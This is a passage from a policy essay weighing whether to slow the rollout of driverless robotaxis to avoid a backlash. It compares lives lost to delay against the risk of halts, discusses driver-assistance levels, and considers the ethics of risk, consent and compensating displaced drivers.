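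If each year of delay leads to about the same number of deaths, we can compare only the lengths of the delays. A one-year slowdown breaks even if it reduces the probability of a twenty-year halt by five percentage points. The table gives the break-even reduction for other lengths of slowdown and halt.

| Slowdown | To prevent a three-month halt | To prevent a two-year halt | To prevent a twenty-year halt |
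|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 33 points | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| Six months | Never worthwhile | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| One year | Never worthwhile | 50 points | 5 points |

A slowdown that lasts longer than the halt it is meant to prevent always leads to more deaths than it prevents. This is a strong argument against slowing down to avoid the kind of halt seen so far, because most of those lasted weeks or months and stopped only part of the industry. Cruise's cars never came back, but Waymo was still growing. A year's delay could be justified only by the risk of a much worse halt than any yet, closer to those faced by new nuclear reactors in the United States or genetically modified crops in Europe.

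Nobody has measured the chance of a halt like that. The closest estimates are in FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), written by a former Waymo engineer. In October the forecaster gave a 7 percent chance that the federal road safety agency would take formal enforcement action before mid-2027. The same page gives a 15 to 20 percent chance to a scenario in which a death or another injured child leads to enforcement and a political backlash. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither is the chance that driverless cars disappear from American roads for decades. A month later, a California state agency that the enforcement forecast did not cover took Waymo off the state's freeways.

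Even a reliable forecast of halts would not be enough, because we would also need to know how much the risk of a halt differs between a faster and a slower rollout. If the next halt comes from a concealed video or a software fault that a company failed to fix, it may be just as likely with 4,000 cars as with 20,000. If each car has the same small chance of causing a scandal, a slower rollout lowers the risk in the early years, but some of that risk is only postponed until the fleet reaches the same size.

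### Arguments against slowing down to avoid a backlash

Brad Templeton, a software developer who had advised Google's driverless car project, made the strongest case for speed. Templeton (2018), in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, estimated that each year of delay would cost 10,000 to 20,000 American lives. He imagined the cars starting at 0.25 percent of their eventual numbers and doubling every year, so that they reached full numbers in nine or ten years. Starting a year later would delay that point by about a year, and the country would lose one year of the full benefit. He wrote that people normally have to justify taking a risk, but that here they also have to justify being cautious.

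A supporter of speed can therefore object that a slowdown accepts deaths we can calculate to guard against a backlash that may never happen. The objection has some force, because researchers have measured how often Waymo's cars injure people and nobody has measured how often haste leads to a ban. But estimates of how many deaths delay causes are less reliable than they look. *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a website criticising Washington, DC, for not allowing robotaxis, calculates that the cars could prevent 44 deaths a year there if they did all the driving, and 4 if they did a tenth of it. It applies an 85 percent reduction in injury crashes to the city's 52 road deaths in 2024. In 2025, by the website's own count, 25 people died, and the same method would give about 21 and 2. Its running total of 135 deaths "since delay began" counts every road death, including those that a realistic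 fleet of robotaxis couldn't have prevented.

The larger estimates also depend on whether a delay now postpones when the cars become common. At the national death rate, losing all of Waymo's current service for a year would directly lead to about two more deaths. Templeton estimates thousands by assuming that growth that starts a year later also finishes about a year later. That is plausible if each year's growth builds on the last. But if growth depends mostly on how many cars a factory can build, a company that has to pause in one city can send its cars to another, and the national rollout may be delayed little or not at all.

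Planning for a backlash can also help to cause one. If a company says its cars are much safer than human drivers but keeps most of them in the depot, residents may wonder what is wrong with the cars. An official who refuses a permit because voters might get angry causes the same delay that their anger might have caused, only sooner. Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for accidents could block systems that would make driving substantially safer.

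Some advocates disagree about whether caution persuades anyone. In 2026, the transport newsletter Changing Lanes published a discussion of a proposal to require driverless cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers. One participant argued that a high standard and a measured pace would persuade undecided people and avoid another setback like Cruise's. Another replied that opponents would keep asking for more whatever the companies offered. A third said that no city would reject a roundabout just because it was less than ten times as safe as the dangerous junction it would replace.

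The New York case supports the second participant's view, since eight cars with specialists at the wheel were enough to mobilise the opposition. But a concession can persuade people who are undecided, and some concessions don't slow the rollout. Cruise could have told officials plainly about the dragging without taking any cars off the road. Such openness may reduce the chance of a halt as much as a slower rollout would, so it makes sense to try it first.

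Another argument is that driverless cars learn by driving, so a slower rollout leaves them more dangerous for longer. Kalra compared them to new human drivers, who get a licence with modest skills because they need to be on the road to become good. Templeton gave the extreme example of a very dangerous early fleet that kills 100 people in its first 100 million miles. If that experience brings forward by one year the time when mature cars replace a trillion miles of human driving, it prevents about 10,500 deaths. He didn't recommend doing this, and criticised Uber for saving money on safety drivers, but he thought such a large number should make people careful about delay.

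Waymo learned without taking anything like that risk, so Templeton's extreme example offers a false choice. His description of how learning slows down is more useful. He suggested that a car might become fairly competent after 100,000 miles, but that the next improvement might take a million miles and the one after that 10 million. If each step takes ten times as many miles, a company that doubles its total mileage every year needs a little over three years for the next step, while one that adds 50 percent a year needs nearly six. Slower growth could therefore leave rare faults in place for years.

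A company can reduce this drawback by continuing to test while it slows only the public service. Waymo's specialists, for example, can drive through freeway construction zones every night without passengers. But proving that deaths are rare still takes a large fleet. Kalra's RAND essay *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles required for a basic test of the death rate, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. At its June pace, Waymo would cover that distance in about 16 months, and a fleet five times as large would take about three.

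Finally, a slower rollout could make a backlash more likely if people come to accept the cars by living with them, as many San Franciscans seem to have done. The best way for a company to address this is to put many cars in a few cities, where residents see them often, and wait before entering others. This would not help much in a state where most voters live outside those cities and know the cars only from the news.

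### Driver assistance first, or driverless cars one city at a time?

Barkenbus's proposal to spread driver assistance before driverless cars has the important advantage of reaching the cars people already buy. If driver assistance took 25 years to reach almost every car, as he thought it might, and the number of lives it saved grew evenly to 10,000 a year, it would save 4,000 lives in the tenth year and about 125,000 over the 25 years. Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 robotaxis could prevent at most about 11 deaths a year.

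Robotaxis may also start by replacing some of the safer human drivers. A commenter on Templeton's post pointed out that the first robotaxis mostly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who are probably less likely than other people to drive drunk. A driver aid in a private car, by contrast, can help when the owner is drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

But these reasons for spreading the aids don't show that driverless cars should wait. Carmakers fit the aids to private cars, while robotaxi companies build and run their own fleets, so keeping Waymo out of Boston for a year would not put automatic brakes in anyone else's car. The aids spread slowly because people keep their cars for so long, as Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the federal road safety agency, told The New Republic. There is also little evidence that drivers who get used to these systems become keener on driverless cars,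 which was the other reason for introducing the aids first.

Some kinds of assistance also create a new danger. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to the driver and acts only when the driver fails to react. A Level 2 system that steers and keeps its distance for an hour gives the driver little to do except watch, and people are bad at watching a machine that almost never makes a mistake. Even Uber's backup driver in Tempe, whose job was to watch, was looking at her phone. At Level 3, a driver who has been doing something else may have to take over at short notice.

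Barkenbus noted in Issues in Science and Technology that drivers had died in Level 2 cars after their attention wandered, and he thought selling Level 3 cars would make matters worse. Yet he recommended Level 2 as one of the first steps. Carmakers should spread the emergency braking and warnings in his proposal as fast as they can, but the systems in it that take over most of the driving have a much weaker safety case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Templeton mentions the hope that an assistance system could become almost crash-proof with a human still driving, but says most people doubt it because a very good system encourages complacency.

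Expanding driverless service gradually avoids this danger, because a driverless car doesn't depend on a supervisor paying attention. If officials allow new places and worse weather in stages, a fault that appears only in snow affects one snowy city instead of twenty, and the halt that follows is likely to be smaller. In terms of the earlier calculation, gradual expansion can reduce both the chance of a halt and the number of lives lost because of it.

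Barkenbus came close to accepting this. He thought Level 4 cars could conceivably work safely in carefully restricted settings, but worried about what would happen when companies expanded those settings for profit. Waymo's trouble on the freeways shows that he was right to worry about expansion. It also suggests that the time for caution is when the cars enter a new setting, since their record on ordinary city streets was already good.

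Another problem, which Kalra raised in her 2016 essay, is that if the law sets one minimum level of safety, companies may aim only to meet it. Gradual expansion gives them a reason to keep improving if every new area or road type requires better evidence than the last. But officials can keep asking for evidence indefinitely. If ten successive stages each added nine months, about as long as California's passenger commission spent on Waymo's latest expansion, the cars would arrive more than seven years later. By RAND's average, that delay would lead to far more deaths than most halts would.

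### Are lives the only thing to count?

In Templeton's argument, a death that driverless cars cause is as bad as one they fail to prevent. Many people don't accept this. He compares the cars to new medicines, which regulators require companies to test for years even though some patients die waiting for a drug that works. We tend to tolerate those deaths because the disease kills the patients, whereas the regulator or the company would be responsible for deaths from a bad drug.

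The reader who raised the point about taxi drivers also thought it was wrong to endanger one person without permission, even to save ten or a hundred others. Templeton replied that society does this constantly. He said truck drivers kill about 4,000 people a year so that goods can arrive sooner than by rail. He asked whether it was really immoral to raise road risk very slightly for a short time to cut it greatly later.

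The reader's objection is serious when a company wants to release cars that are worse than human drivers. Kalra considered such a release in 2016, because early use might improve the cars fast enough to save more people overall. Pedestrians would then face extra danger, without having agreed to it, for the benefit of people in the future. The objection is much weaker when the cars make the street safer for nearly everyone.

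A rollout that makes nearly everyone safer can still leave some people worse off. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a deliberately extreme example in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*. Suppose every car became driverless tomorrow and road deaths fell from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims were children in school crossings, hit by cars speeding through red lights. Few people would find that acceptable, even though it would save 30,000 lives. Koopman concludes that driverless cars should have to meet several conditions at once, such as causing no more harm overall than human drivers, adding no substantial risk for any group of road users, and obeying traffic law unless there is a good reason not to. Once the cars meet these conditions, he sees no reason to hold them back until they are perfect.

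This is a better guide than a single total, and it need not delay the rollout much. Waymo's cars hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would, so they don't appear to be moving risk from passengers to people on foot. Their behaviour around school buses is a possible exception, which a city could deal with by keeping the cars off certain streets at certain hours. The conditions would cause long delays only if officials kept adding to them or set ones that no car could meet.

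How to share out risk on the road depends partly on what people want. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that programmers should consider how vulnerable each road user is, and whether that person chose or agreed to the risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans how a driverless car should behave in various traffic situations. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. They made these choices on a screen, but their answers suggest that people would not necessarily insist on a car that protects its passengers at everyone else's expense.

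Individual consent is impossible in practice, because a single resident who refused could keep the cars out of a whole city. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Van de Poel treats introducing any new technology as an experiment on society and proposes 16 conditions for it. He replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body and some say for the people affected in how the experiment runs and when it stops. Because a majority could still sacrifice a minority, he adds protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of benefits and dangers, and compensation for irreversible harm. He also wants those in charge to expand the experiment deliberately, watch for harm and be able to stop.

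Permits that cover one area or one type of road meet several of these conditions. Van de Poel's requirement that people can withdraw is harder to meet, since a pedestrian can't avoid the cars without avoiding the street. It is also unclear which democratic body should decide. California's state agencies answer to elected officials, but San Francisco's residents can't use a city election to remove the cars. But a local vote to keep out cars that are much safer than human drivers could put visitors, and residents who voted to allow the cars, in more danger.

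Drivers' losses are the hardest to include in a count of lives. The ride-hailing drivers quoted in *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) worried about their jobs and about companies releasing cars too early, after testing them in easier conditions than real streets. A slower rollout spreads the job losses over more years, but a rough calculation suggests this is an expensive way to help the drivers.

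Suppose robotaxis replace 8,000 drivers who each cover 40,000 miles a year. At the national death rate and Waymo's injury figures, they might prevent about three deaths and 1,000 injury crashes a year. Paying each driver the $20,000 that Beraja and Zorzi estimated would cost $160 million in total, paid once. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million, so the payments would equal the value of preventing about 12 deaths. A four-year delay would lead to about that many deaths. Counting injuries as well, paying the drivers would be better than even a much shorter delay. If nobody will pay them, the drivers have good reason to ask for a delay, even though it would also harm other people.

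Other effects are hard to compare with deaths. People who wrote to California's regulators about robotaxis in San Francisco complained that the cars blocked traffic and emergency vehicles, according to *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). Critics also fear constant surveillance by the cars' cameras, and a single company that controls a city's transport and can charge what it likes. The benefits include freeing up the hours people now spend driving and giving more independence to those who can't drive. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) argues that the balance depends on regulation, and that officials can act against monopoly before one company dominates. Most of these problems call for rules about how the cars operate. A slower rollout would give officials more time to write those rules, though they might not use it.

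Counting only the lives that driverless cars could save can also distract from other ways to prevent road deaths. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) objects that promoters present the cars as the sole solution. The New Republic lists cheaper measures that already work, including roundabouts, better street lighting and enforcement of speed limits. A city that postponed these because it expected robotaxis to solve the problem could easily lose more lives than it saved, since people will still do most of the driving for many years. But keeping robotaxis out wouldn't put these measures in place, and for the most part a city can have both.
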